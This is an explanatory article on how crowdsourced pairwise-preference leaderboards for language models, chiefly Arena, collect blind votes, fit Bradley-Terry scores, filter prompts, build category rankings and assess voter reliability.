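# How crowdsourced pairwise preference leaderboards for language models are built

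## What is a pairwise preference leaderboard?

A pairwise preference leaderboard ranks language models using many people's choices between two answers at a time. A visitor to a public website types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Anyone can take part, and a statistical procedure turns the votes into one score per model. The best-known example is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Its text ranking dated 22 November covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

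### The course of one battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Each battle consists of one question, answers from two models, and the vote that follows. Suppose a visitor wants a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the visitor types this request, called the prompt, into a text box. Arena doesn't supply a list of questions, so the prompt can be about anything, such as a tax problem or a limerick.

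The platform picks two models and sends both the same prompt. Their responses appear as answers A and B. One of them may come from an unreleased model, because developers can enter such models under codenames. In August 2025, for instance, Arena revealed that visitors had been voting on Google's image generator Gemini 2.5 Flash Image under the name "Nano-Banana".

If neither letter stands out, the visitor can ask for changes, and the same two models answer again. *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' account of the method (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reported an average of 1.3 rounds per conversation, so at least seven in ten conversations ended after the first pair of answers. The visitor then votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". A vote for A or B is a decisive vote.

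The site shows the models' names only after the visitor votes, because a visitor who knows that answer A comes from a famous company may vote for the company. A vote cast before the names appear is a blind vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only blind votes count towards the ranking. Visitors can also choose both models themselves or talk to a single model, but nothing they do in those modes affects the scores. If a visitor keeps chatting after a blind vote, the site draws two models again for the next answer so that the next vote is also blind.

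Arena then adds the vote to all the earlier ones. In its first months, Chatbot Arena used Elo, a chess rating system that moves points from loser to winner after each game. Arena now recomputes every model's score from all the votes at once, which statisticians call a fit. The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each competitor a single strength. The vote on the boiler letter takes effect at the next fit, which slightly raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with still smaller effects on the models those two have met in other battles. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post in which the founders' research group described the change, gave steadier ratings and more precise error ranges as the reasons. Many people still call an Arena score an "Elo".

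Visitors can use expensive models for free, which is a good part of why they come. In return, according to Arena's *How It Works*, the company collects their prompts and passes some of their feedback to model developers, who use it to improve their products. Arena also releases part of the data for research.

### Why a choice, and why live questions

Chiang and colleagues decided against asking each visitor for a mark out of ten because a site open to everyone cannot make its users grade alike. One visitor might give an eight to any letter without mistakes, while another would give the same letter a five. If the site averaged such marks, a model could rank higher because it happened to get generous graders or easy questions. In a battle, one person judges both answers to the same prompt, so the judge's generosity and the question's difficulty affect both sides equally and largely cancel out.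 Choosing is also quicker than grading, which helps when the judges are volunteers.

A vote carries little information. It does not record how much better the winner was, so a slight preference for a friendlier last line counts as much as a preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. A win also does not mean that the answer was good, although the "both are bad" button catches some of those cases. Scores based on these votes therefore compare a model with its competitors rather than with a fixed standard.

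A leaderboard also has to rank models when most pairs have few or no direct comparisons. In their 2023 launch post, the Arena founders wanted a system that could work without enough votes on every pair, place a new model after relatively few battles, and produce a single ranking. The first requirement has since become much more important, because the 427 models on the November 2026 list make 90,951 possible pairs. Many of those pairs can never be compared directly, because one model was removed from the site before the other was added. FastChat-T5, a small model added in the first week, is still on the list at rank 424. Its position relative to a 2026 model depends on chains of shared opponents, in which it lost to one model, that model lost to a later one, and so on.

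The second decision was to let visitors bring their own questions. Most tests of language models, called benchmarks, use a fixed set of questions. A typical example is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects. Once a set is public, its questions and answers can end up in the text used to train later models, and a model may then do well because it has seen the answers. Researchers call this contamination. A second problem is that many everyday tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord, have no single correct answer to use as a key.

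Chiang and colleagues sorted benchmarks by the source of their questions and the standard for judging answers. MMLU has fixed questions with known answers. MT-Bench, an earlier test from the same circle of researchers, also has fixed questions, but a strong language model judges the answers to approximate human preference. Programming contests such as Codeforces supply new questions every week and check answers for correctness automatically. Chatbot Arena has the remaining combination, new questions judged by human preference.

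That choice has drawbacks, which the founders partly acknowledged. Fixed tests with known answers are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but no one can rerun past battles with the same visitors under the same conditions. Different models on the leaderboard have also answered different sets of questions. The protection against contamination is incomplete too. In June 2025, Arena estimated that around 70% of prompts each month were fresh and concluded that no model could predict what it would face. That conclusion seems too strong, because about 30% of prompts were not fresh by that count, and a developer who knows what kinds of questions are common can train for them without knowing any specific question in advance.

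### From research project to company

LMSYS, a research collective, created Chatbot Arena soon after releasing its own open model, Vicuna, because it needed a way to compare Vicuna with other models. The site began collecting votes in April 2023 and had 4,700 valid ones after about a week. By January 2024 it had around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and was typically receiving only one or two thousand votes a day. When Chiang, Zheng and colleagues presented *Chatbot Arena* at a machine-learning conference in 2024, they reported over 1.5 million votes in their slides.

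In September of that year, the project moved from LMSYS's site to its own because, LMSYS explained in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), it needed independence. It became a company, LMArena, in spring 2025. According to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, its leaders were Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, both recently postdoctoral researchers at Berkeley, and their adviser Ion Stoica. On 28 January 2026, the company dropped "LM", for language model, from its name and became Arena. Arena said in the announcement that the site had more than 5 million monthly users. The site had long since expanded beyond text, and it now runs separate rankings for web development, images, video, search and more.

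Arena's money comes from AI Evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, described the service as detailed performance analysis for model developers and other firms, drawn from the site's users. By June 2026 it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, though customers pay by use, so the income does not recur automatically as it would with a subscription. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, as HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Some of the developers on the leaderboard are thus also Arena's customers, which gives more weight to arguments, older than the paid service, over how much private testing the large developers get.

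Published totals of Arena's votes vary widely. In June 2026 Arena claimed more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations across the whole platform, or roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. On the same day, Constantin gave a total of more than 10 million evaluations. The November text ranking is based on 9.2 million votes, which is the relevant total for judging that ranking. Votes on images, video and code must explain part of the gap between these totals, and votes that do not qualify for any ranking may explain more, but Arena did not break down its total.

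Other sites have adopted the format. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs arenas for image and video generators, and Design Arena runs one for visual design. On Roboflow's arena for vision models, visitors upload a picture with their prompt, and the model names again stay hidden until the vote. TTS Arena, a public site for models that read text aloud, differs more from the original Arena. According to TTS Arena's *Ranking*, a vote counts only if the prompt came from the site's own random pool, so voters do not choose the prompts that affect the ranking. The site also orders models by the bottom of their error range, while Arena orders them by the score itself. This cautious rule places new models with few votes lower, and it can change which model comes first, as the top of Arena's own table shows.

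### How to read a row

These were the first three rows of the text ranking for the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, as they appeared in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the weekly digest of a Chinese technology news site:

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ±10 | 4,255 | $2 / $10 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ±5 | 28,856 | $2 / $10 |
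| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ±8 | 5,611 | $1.50 / $7.50 |

All three models are Google's. The word in brackets is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, and the same model can hold several places under different settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 7th with the "High" setting and 13th without it. The price is what a developer pays for input and output text, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of words. It does not affect the rank.

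The votes column gives the number of battles a model's score is based on. This number can fall as well as rise. Between the middle and the end of November, Carbon's count fell from 4,273 to 4,255 and several older models lost a few hundred votes, while Argon's count rose by about 8,000. The most likely explanation is that Arena discards some votes after they are cast, and that Carbon received few or no new ones in that period.

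A model's score is its strength from the fit, on a scale that resembles chess ratings. The gap between two models' scores determines the expected win rate, so adding 200 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged. With a gap of 100 points, the stronger model should win about 64% of the time. In mid-November, Carbon had 1526 points and Argon 1522, which gave Carbon an expected win rate of about 50.6% against Argon. A visitor would have needed a great many battles to notice any difference. Even models far apart on the list can have fairly close scores. The model at rank 100 had 1439 points at the time, so Carbon's expected win rate against it was only about 62%.

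The figure after the ± sign describes the confidence interval, which accounts for chance in which visitors voted on which prompts. If Arena collected its votes again many times and computed an interval each time, a stated share of those intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true score. In the table, Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537 and Argon's from 1515 to 1525. Carbon's is twice as wide because it has far fewer votes. The two intervals overlap, and IT之家 advises readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties. The mid-November table on Arena's own site also had a column called rank spread, which gave both models a range of first to third place.

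TTS Arena's rule would have reversed the order that week. Carbon's lower end was 1516 and Argon's was 1517, so Argon would have led by one point with the same votes.

Scores from different rankings are not on the same scale. In the last week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked only fourth for web development with 1769 points, 242 more than it had for text.

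## Whose questions are asked, and which are counted?

Arena's overall ranking is an average over the prompts that visitors happen to type. Arena does not sample from a defined population, as a polling firm does when it wants to know what French adults think. Nobody decided how much of the average should concern tax law or fan fiction, and the mix does not match any identifiable population, such as office workers or chatbot users in general.

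The mix of prompts can decide which model ranks first. Suppose the site has only two models, and model A beats model B in 70% of battles about programming and 45% of all other battles. If 30% of prompts are about programming, A wins 52.5% of battles overall and ranks first. If programming falls to 15% of prompts, A wins just under 49% and ranks second, although neither model has changed.

### What visitors ask

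The founders' 2024 paper covers the site's first nine months. By LMSYS's count, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. To sort the prompts by topic, the researchers turned each one into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, compressed the list to five numbers, and ran an algorithm that grouped nearby prompts into 600 clusters. The largest cluster held about 1% of all prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then read ten prompts from each cluster and named its topic.

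LMSYS took its hundreds of small topic clusters as evidence of diversity, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because the method splits broad subjects finely. Basic Python, Python games and SQL databases each form their own cluster, so programming could still dominate the site. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, from November 2025, uses broader groups. Software and IT accounted for about 28% of prompts, writing and language for 25%, and the natural and social sciences for 17%. A prompt can belong to several groups, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

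The 2024 paper also described the users as mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. This description was based on the founders' expectation, not a survey, and is probably out of date. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, the site had 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026, twice as many as in January. With that many visitors, most can't be people who study language models, though those who vote may still differ from those who only chat.

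The mix of prompts also shifts with events. When Google's image generator Nano-Banana drew many visitors in August 2025, some asked for pictures in parts of the site where the models could answer only in text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the site has counted votes from some ordinary chats that it converts into battles, and the prompts in these chats are longer, harder and more often about coding.

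Such shifts make it harder to compare models from different years. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs of models. This matters little for models on the site in the same month, because each gets a similar mix of prompts. But FastChat-T5's score is based on prompts from 2023, and a model from 2026 was never tested on those.

### What Arena filters out

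Arena removes prompts that ask a model who it is, along with their votes, and limits how often the same prompt can count. Its current deduplication method dates from 14 July 2025. Arena computes a hash of each prompt, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same, and counts how often each hash appears. For each of the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, it keeps a limited number of battles and discards the rest, which removes about 10% of all votes. Since some of their battles are kept, these prompts must have supplied more than a tenth of the votes.

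Many of the repeated prompts are probably greetings and stock tests. LMSYS had earlier found users who typed "hi" a hundred times, and a choice between two greetings is weak evidence about either model. The filter still involves a decision about whose questions matter. If thousands of people want help with the same thing, a plain average over visitors' needs would count that request thousands of times, while Arena's average counts it only up to a limit. The filter also misses repeated requests that are worded differently, such as two requests for the same poem, because a hash normally matches only identical text.

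On 2 September 2025, Arena added a separate filter for misplaced picture requests, using a language model to find them among the votes for its vision ranking, in which visitors upload a picture and models reply in text. Six days later it did the same for the text ranking. In October it added a rule excluding battles in which a model was paired with itself, which can happen when the site briefly runs one model through two connections.

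On 13 January 2026, Arena rebuilt the whole process to apply its filters more consistently across votes. The filters had evidently missed some votes before. Arena reported only minimal changes in the rankings, but said larger ones were possible for models and leaderboards with few votes. The inconsistencies therefore had little effect overall, though these results don't measure how much the filters themselves change the rankings.

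The same update brought deduplication to the text-to-image and video rankings. Until then, the image ranking had also differed from the text ranking in that some of its prompts were ready-made rather than supplied by visitors. Arena had published separate categories for the two kinds. In February 2026 it replaced them with categories by subject and started filtering out image prompts that were noisy or too vague.

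### How far the topic changes the result

In the 2024 paper, LMSYS measured how topic affects win rates by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. The researchers gave both models 30 prompts from each of eight topic clusters and used GPT-4 Turbo, rather than visitors, to judge the answers. The last column below converts GPT-4's win rate into the lead it would imply on Arena's scale.

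| Topic | GPT-4's win rate | Implied lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Python game programming | 96.7% | 585 |
| C/C++ multi-threading | 86.7% | 325 |
| SQL database queries | 73.3% | 176 |
| Poetry writing | 66.7% | 120 |
| Basic Python | 65.0% | 108 |
| Linguistic analysis and wordplay | 58.3% | 58 |
| Travel planning | 58.3% | 58 |
| Film recommendations | 53.3% | 23 |

With only thirty prompts, the margin of error on the film result is about 18 percentage points either way, so neighbouring rows could easily swap places, but chance cannot account for the gap between the top and bottom rows. The choice of judge is also a concern, because GPT-4 Turbo was grading a closely related model. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Such a bias would probably have helped GPT-4 on every topic, though, so it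 doesn't explain why Llama nearly matched it on films but lost 29 times out of 30 on games.

Visitors' votes on a later Llama model followed a similar pattern. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) reports that Llama-3-70b-Instruct won around 60% of its battles against top models when the prompt was open-ended and creative, such as a request for the first chapter of a novel. It did worse on reasoning questions with a definite answer. If visitors had submitted only creative prompts, the model would have ranked above those competitors.

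### Rankings by category

Arena's main response has been to publish more rankings. For each category, it selects the battles whose prompts belong there and fits scores to those battles alone. Language models do much of the sorting, so the category rankings depend on how they classify prompts as well as on how people vote.

The first attempt to single out difficult prompts was the Hard category, from LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024). A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six of seven criteria: it is specific, complex and useful in real life, and a good answer requires creativity, technical accuracy, problem-solving and knowledge of a field. About a third of all prompts qualify, including, for example, one about how to get rid of algae in a freshwater aquarium.

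Arena Expert, introduced on 5 November 2025, is much stricter and admits 5.5% of prompts. A DeepSeek model reads the prompt, without the two answers, and estimates whether it reflects the reasoning and framing of an expert in the field. LMArena tuned the model's instructions on a sample of its own data. About 3.8% of all prompts are both hard and expert, so nearly a third of expert prompts fail the test for Hard. According to LMArena, the prompts that fail are typically advanced but non-technical, such as a request to analyse the communication failures behind a railway incident.

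Arena labels prompts as Expert based on their wording, without checking who wrote them. Its help pages therefore overstate what the company knows when they describe these prompts as the work of "expert contributors". One of LMArena's examples is a misspelt request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory, which could have come from a professor or from a student preparing for an exam. LMArena expects its labels to be noisier than those of human experts.

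Expert prompts separate the models modestly more than prompts in general do. Because scores based on fewer votes vary more by chance, LMArena drew 20 random samples from all prompts and from the hard ones, each with as many votes as the Expert category. It then compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the top 30 models. The gap averaged 56 points in the samples from all prompts and 66 in those from hard prompts, compared with 84 for expert prompts. At these gaps, the first of the 30 models should beat the last about 58% of the time on all prompts and 62% on expert prompts.

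The tradeoff is lower precision. At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning led the Expert ranking with 1501 ± 26 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth with 1465 ± 12, so the two intervals overlapped.

A model's rank can change considerably with the kind of prompt. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on general and expert prompts in December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning scored 1460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1465, practically a tie. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440, so Opus should win nearly 65% of their battles. Models that reason at length before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the others scored a median of 9 points lower. Some models in each group went the other way, and Opus 4.5 gained more without its reasoning mode than with it.

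Which votes count towards a category depends on the rule for sorting prompts, and Arena sometimes changes that rule retroactively. In October 2025 it found that its Coding category contained prompts that only looked like code, for example because they used Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It removed those prompts from the category, so past votes on them no longer counted towards it.

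Arena also sorts prompts by occupation. LMArena started from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job classification and adapted it to what visitors ask. It merged law with government, added philosophy and religion, and dropped the military for lack of prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns each prompt to any number of the resulting 23 groups, and the eight largest have their own rankings. At launch, Claude models dominated software and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro excelled in writing and science, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine. The labels describe the subject of a prompt, not the visitor's job, so someone worried about a rash contributes to the medical ranking just as a doctor does.

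LMArena used these groups to refit the scores, giving each of the eight large occupations equal weight regardless of how many prompts it had. It left out the other 15 because giving a few votes heavy weight would have made the scores erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1450 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1445, o3 with 1441 and GPT-5 with 1440, but margins of error of 5 to 7 points leave the order among these four uncertain. This is the only ranking here whose mix of subjects was chosen deliberately. Equal weights are no more natural than the visitors' own mix, since far more people need help with writing than with mathematics, but readers can see the weights and disagree with them.

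LMArena compared its Expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which experts judge work from many occupations, and found the two largely consistent. The comparison covers only five models that both had tested under similar settings. The rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs of models if OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning, and on seven if it tested the version without. LMArena did not know which version OpenAI had used.

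### Whether one ranking can serve everyone

Category rankings do not settle whether the overall ranking is worth having. Two research groups studied this question in 2026. Both used a set of 140,000 conversations held between 17 April and 25 July 2025, which Arena (2025) released.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted one global ranking to all the votes and a separate ranking to every group with at least 50 votes, grouping votes by language, language family, type of task, and combinations of language and task. This produced 389 rankings, including the global one.

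Rankings differed considerably between language families. The top five models in the global ranking each moved by 5 to 14 places on average from one family to another. Grok 4, third overall, ranked last, at 52nd, for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

The researchers next looked for a small set of rankings, called a portfolio, that would represent nearly all the votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a set probability of winning, such as 65%. Their simplest algorithm picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and continues until it reaches a target. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold.

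Moondra and colleagues interpret those figures as evidence that visitors fall into five camps, but the English-speaking majority seems unlikely to divide itself among the camps they found. With the threshold at 65%, the five rankings came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics prompts, Arabic code prompts, and Romanian prompts that called for specialist knowledge.

A likelier explanation is how coverage is measured. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, and that ranking doesn't have to be chosen beforehand. Two meaningless rankings could therefore cover 100% of votes if one had enormous gaps between the models and the other were the same ranking reversed, because one of the two would predict any vote with near certainty. Rankings from very small groups come close to this, because 50 votes among 52 models hardly constrain the scores and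 can produce huge gaps.

Moondra and colleagues give an example of how little evidence such a ranking may rest on. In Italian creative writing, Llama 4 Maverick had beaten GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 had beaten an Amazon model, but nobody had compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fit still ranked all four in a single order. Coverage was also calculated from the same votes that had produced the rankings. A more convincing test would assign each vote to a ranking in advance, for example by the language of its prompt, and then predict votes that the fit had not used.

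Two more of their figures sound worse for Arena than they are. In one count, 72% of decisive votes cancelled out, meaning that each could be matched with an opposite vote on the same pair of models. But if one model beats another 64% of the time, the 36 losing votes in every hundred cancel 36 of the winning ones, for a total of 72. A 100-point gap between two models is enough to produce this result, even if all visitors have the same taste and vote with some randomness. The researchers also wrote that a 50-point gap, the distance between first and 50th place on Arena's site in May 2026, gives the leader a 53% win rate. They used a different formula from Arena's, under which the win rate would be 57%.

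The disagreement between languages remains. Scores varied much less across random groups of votes than across language groups, which supports the view that language matters, provided the random groups were equally small. A visitor who writes in Arabic therefore has some reason to distrust the overall ranking, but even less reason to trust one fitted to a few dozen Arabic votes.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method Frick and colleagues presented in 2025, goes further than dividing prompts into categories. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives each model one strength for all prompts, but Prompt-to-Leaderboard learns from past votes how each model's strength varies with the prompt. It then predicts a complete ranking for each new prompt, so a request for a sonnet and a request for a database query can get different rankings.

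According to Contrary Research, Arena introduced the method because some models ranked too low when the prompts they were given did not suit their strengths. In February 2026 Arena released a commercial service based on the same idea, Max, which was trained on more than 5 million votes and sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best. A ranking for a single prompt is only a prediction, because nobody has voted on most pairs of models for that exact prompt. Its accuracy is limited by how closely the new prompt resembles the old ones.

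*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single ranking but changes its goal. It starts with an example of six models, *a* to *f*. In one population, 60% of people rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, ten groups of equal size hold ten different orders, chosen so that every pair of models gets the same vote totals as in the first. The Bradley-Terry model works from these totals, so it produces the same ranking for both populations, with *a* first and *f* last.

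Now suppose people try the top three models. In the second population, everyone finds their favourite among a, b and c. In the first, 40% find only the three models they like least. To rule this out, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a condition from the theory of elections called local stability. A top k is locally stable unless more than 1/k of people prefer the same outside model to all k models in it. The first population's top three fails this condition because 40% of people, more than the limit of one third, prefer f to all three.

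Their algorithm builds the top group in rounds. It picks a few models that suit many people, sets aside the people those models serve well, and repeats this for the rest. To turn groups into a ranking, one version builds groups of increasing size and lists the new members of each in turn, while another adds a single model per round. The first version has a weak mathematical guarantee. When each group is twice the size of the last, the share of dissatisfied people can still be about 64 times the 1/k limit, so the guarantee is uninformative unless k exceeds 64. The case for the method therefore depends on how it performs in practice.

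The researchers simulated a population using the 20 highest-ranked models in the Arena data and the 20 largest prompt categories, with a separate group of people for each category. Each person's ranking of the models was a random variation on the Bradley-Terry ranking for their category. When people stayed close to their group's ranking, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking broke the condition at the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only at the top five, and with a great deal of variation it never failed. Both new methods satisfied the condition throughout the simulation.

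The two largest categories held 30% of the people, and both put a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro first. That preview was sixth in the overall ranking, so 30% of people preferred it to everything in the top five, which exceeds the 20% limit. The failure is less alarming because the model in first place overall was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later version of the one these people preferred.

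Using the method on a real site would also be difficult. It has to choose each visitor's pairs based on their earlier answers, and it needs several answers from the same person. In the simulation, half the people under the first version made 24 or more comparisons, while Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average. The simulation also gives each person one fixed order of preference, whereas a real visitor may prefer one model for code and another for poems.

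### Knowing who the voters are

A platform could also recruit a panel whose ages, countries and occupations match a chosen population, and rank models by that panel's votes. Showdown, a leaderboard from the data-labelling company Scale AI, partly follows this approach. Its voters use Scale's chat application for whatever they like, and the application occasionally shows them two answers to choose between. They can skip a comparison or opt out altogether.

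Unlike Arena, Scale has these people's CVs, and a language model assigns each person's latest job title to one of 12 professions. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, combined this information with more than 580,000 prompts from ordinary chats and, by Scale Labs' count, 108,176 prompts from battles. People in science and engineering mainly wanted problems solved, while lawyers did a lot of drafting. Profession also affected which models people preferred, and topic alone did not account for the differences. Arena's occupational rankings can't detect such an effect, because they sort prompts by subject without information about the person asking.

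Showdown's voters are still not a representative panel, since they gave Scale a CV, use its application and were not drawn at random from a wider public. Their ranking differed from Arena's. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), GPT-5 Chat was first on 20 September 2025, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. In LMArena's ranking with equal weights for eight occupations, published about six weeks later, GPT-5 Chat was 11th. The two platforms also differ in which models they include and how they correct for answer style, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the voters.

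## What does a blind vote record, and how reliable is it?

The log of nearly 1.8 million battles that LMSYS published in August 2024 lists, for each battle, the two models, the button the visitor pressed, the time, and a hash of the visitor's network address. It also lists the prompt's language, the length of the prompt and the answers, and labels for features such as code. It doesn't include the text of the conversations or any reasons for the votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that visitors chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of these battles and "tie" in 18.7%, so about 64% of votes picked a winner.

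In the ordinary chats that Arena now converts into battles, visitors can skip the vote. Arena ignores the skips, so every vote it keeps from these chats is decisive.

### What blinding removes

A blind vote can reflect a company's reputation only if the visitor works out which company's model wrote the answer. Hiding the names does not fully prevent this, because a visitor can ask a model what it is called. In 2024 LMSYS removed conversations that contained words such as GPT, Claude, OpenAI and Anthropic. This kind of filter also removes harmless conversations, such as one about the history of OpenAI.

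In July 2025 Arena strengthened this filter with a language model that checks for attempts to extract a model's identity. Arena discards conversations labeled as identity leaks, along with others associated with them. Fewer than 4% of votes get the label, so not many visitors ask a model directly which one it is.

Arena's first video rankings, launched in August 2025, came from battles on Discord, a group chat service, where members could vote on the videos from each other's prompts as well as their own. The models' names appeared after the second vote on a battle, so to count only blind votes, Arena excluded any cast after that. It also published a separate ranking based on votes by the people who had written the prompts, who presumably knew best what they had wanted to see. The video battles later moved to Arena's website, where only a prompt's author can vote, and Arena dropped the separate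 ranking in March 2026.

A determined person can often identify a hidden model without asking what it is. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) identified models from their answers to ordinary prompts. They were right more than 80% of the time for models with public weights, and around 40 to 50% of the time, still better than chance, for models available only through a company's own service. The identity filter doesn't catch these conversations because they contain no question about identity. Few ordinary visitors would go to this trouble, so the result matters mainly for people who want to cast false votes.

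Visitors may still recognise a familiar style, or prefer it without recognising it. Some evidence comes from the converted chats, in which a visitor first talks to a model they chose by name and the site then brings in two anonymous ones. Arena found that an anonymous model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. The visitor may have recognised the company's style, or the new model may have continued the conversation more smoothly. Arena did not separate these explanations, but since May 2026 it has corrected for the advantage when it calculates the scores.

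### How often visitors agree with experts

To check the quality of the votes, LMSYS drew a random sample of 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo had faced either Llama-2-13b, a small open model from Meta, or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, whom the paper calls experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The students were more careful than most visitors, but they weren't necessarily specialists in the prompts' subjects.

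Visitors and experts agreed in 73% to 83% of cases, and the two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the disagreement between the experts to differences in taste on prompts with no single correct answer. It estimated that visitors and experts disagreed 5 to 10 percentage points more often than the two experts did, mostly because visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

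The agreement rates look less impressive given which models were compared. GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than both opponents and won most battles whoever was judging. Two people who ignored the answers and picked GPT-4 Turbo at random about 85% of the time would agree in roughly three battles out of four. The table below compares the agreement LMSYS found with the agreement expected if each judge had voted at random but kept the same overall win rate for GPT-4 Turbo.

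| Judges compared | Against Llama-2-13b: found | Expected by chance | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo: found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Visitors and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The chance figures assume that every judgment picked one of the two answers, and they would be lower if some judgments were ties. Even so, much of the agreement arises because the models were unevenly matched, and visitors agreed with the first expert on the Llama battles no more often than chance would predict. The sample was also small, so each figure has a margin of error of around five points or more. The gap that LMSYS attributed to visitors' mistakes is similarly uncertain. It averaged about 15 points in the Llama battles but only one point in the GPT-3.5 battles, where visitors agreed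 with the second expert more often than the first expert did.

Win rates better show how such errors affect a ranking. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama in 81.2% of battles, and the experts in 89.4% and 86.9%. Visitors preferred it to GPT-3.5 in 76.3% of battles, and the experts in 82.5% and 89.4%. All the judges put GPT-4 Turbo first, but visitors gave it a smaller lead. On Arena's scale, its lead over Llama was about 254 points among visitors, compared with 329 to 370 among the experts.

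Careless voting would have this effect, because random votes pull every win rate towards 50%. If 18% of visitors had voted at random in the Llama battles and the rest had voted like the experts, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate would have fallen from 88% to 81%. Random votes spread evenly over the pairs shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, but the site then needs more votes to detect a given difference.

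Errors that favour one kind of answer are more serious, because collecting more votes does not remove them. If visitors regularly prefer fluent wrong answers to clumsy correct ones, a model that writes fluent wrong answers will be ranked too high. The expert check did not test for such patterns. It also involved models that were far apart, whereas the models at the top of today's ranking are close together, so their differences are probably harder to see.

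LMSYS also had GPT-4 judge the same battles. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the visitors did.

### Finding voters who do not judge the answers

Some visitors click without reading. In the 2024 paper, LMSYS proposed detecting them by comparing each visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It identified visitors by network address, so people who share a connection may have counted as one voter.

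The test first gives each vote a p-value, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the vote is unusual. Suppose 99 people have voted on a pair, and nine of them preferred the second model. If a new visitor prefers the second model, that makes ten such votes out of 100, so p is 0.10. If the visitor prefers the first model, p is 1.

One unusual vote proves nothing, because some people have unusual tastes. The test therefore pools a visitor's p-values using Fisher's combination test, a standard method that adds their natural logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. A vote with a p-value of 0.10 adds 4.6 to the total, and one with a p-value of 1 adds nothing. If a visitor votes like everyone else, the total should rarely exceed a limit taken from the chi-squared distribution, and this limit rises with the number of votes.

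LMSYS compares the total with the limit at five points chosen at random among the visitor's first 100 votes. With fixed points, a dishonest visitor could behave well just before each check. Since five checks mean five chances of a false alarm, each uses a fifth of α, the error rate LMSYS is willing to accept. With α at 0.1, each check should flag at most about 2% of normal visitors.

After ten votes, the limit at this setting is 35.0. If all ten were on pairs like the one above, eight votes for the unpopular model would give a total of 36.8, and the test would flag the visitor. Seven would give 32.2, which is under the limit. Someone who clicked at random would vote for the unpopular model about five times, for a total of about 23, and would usually pass.

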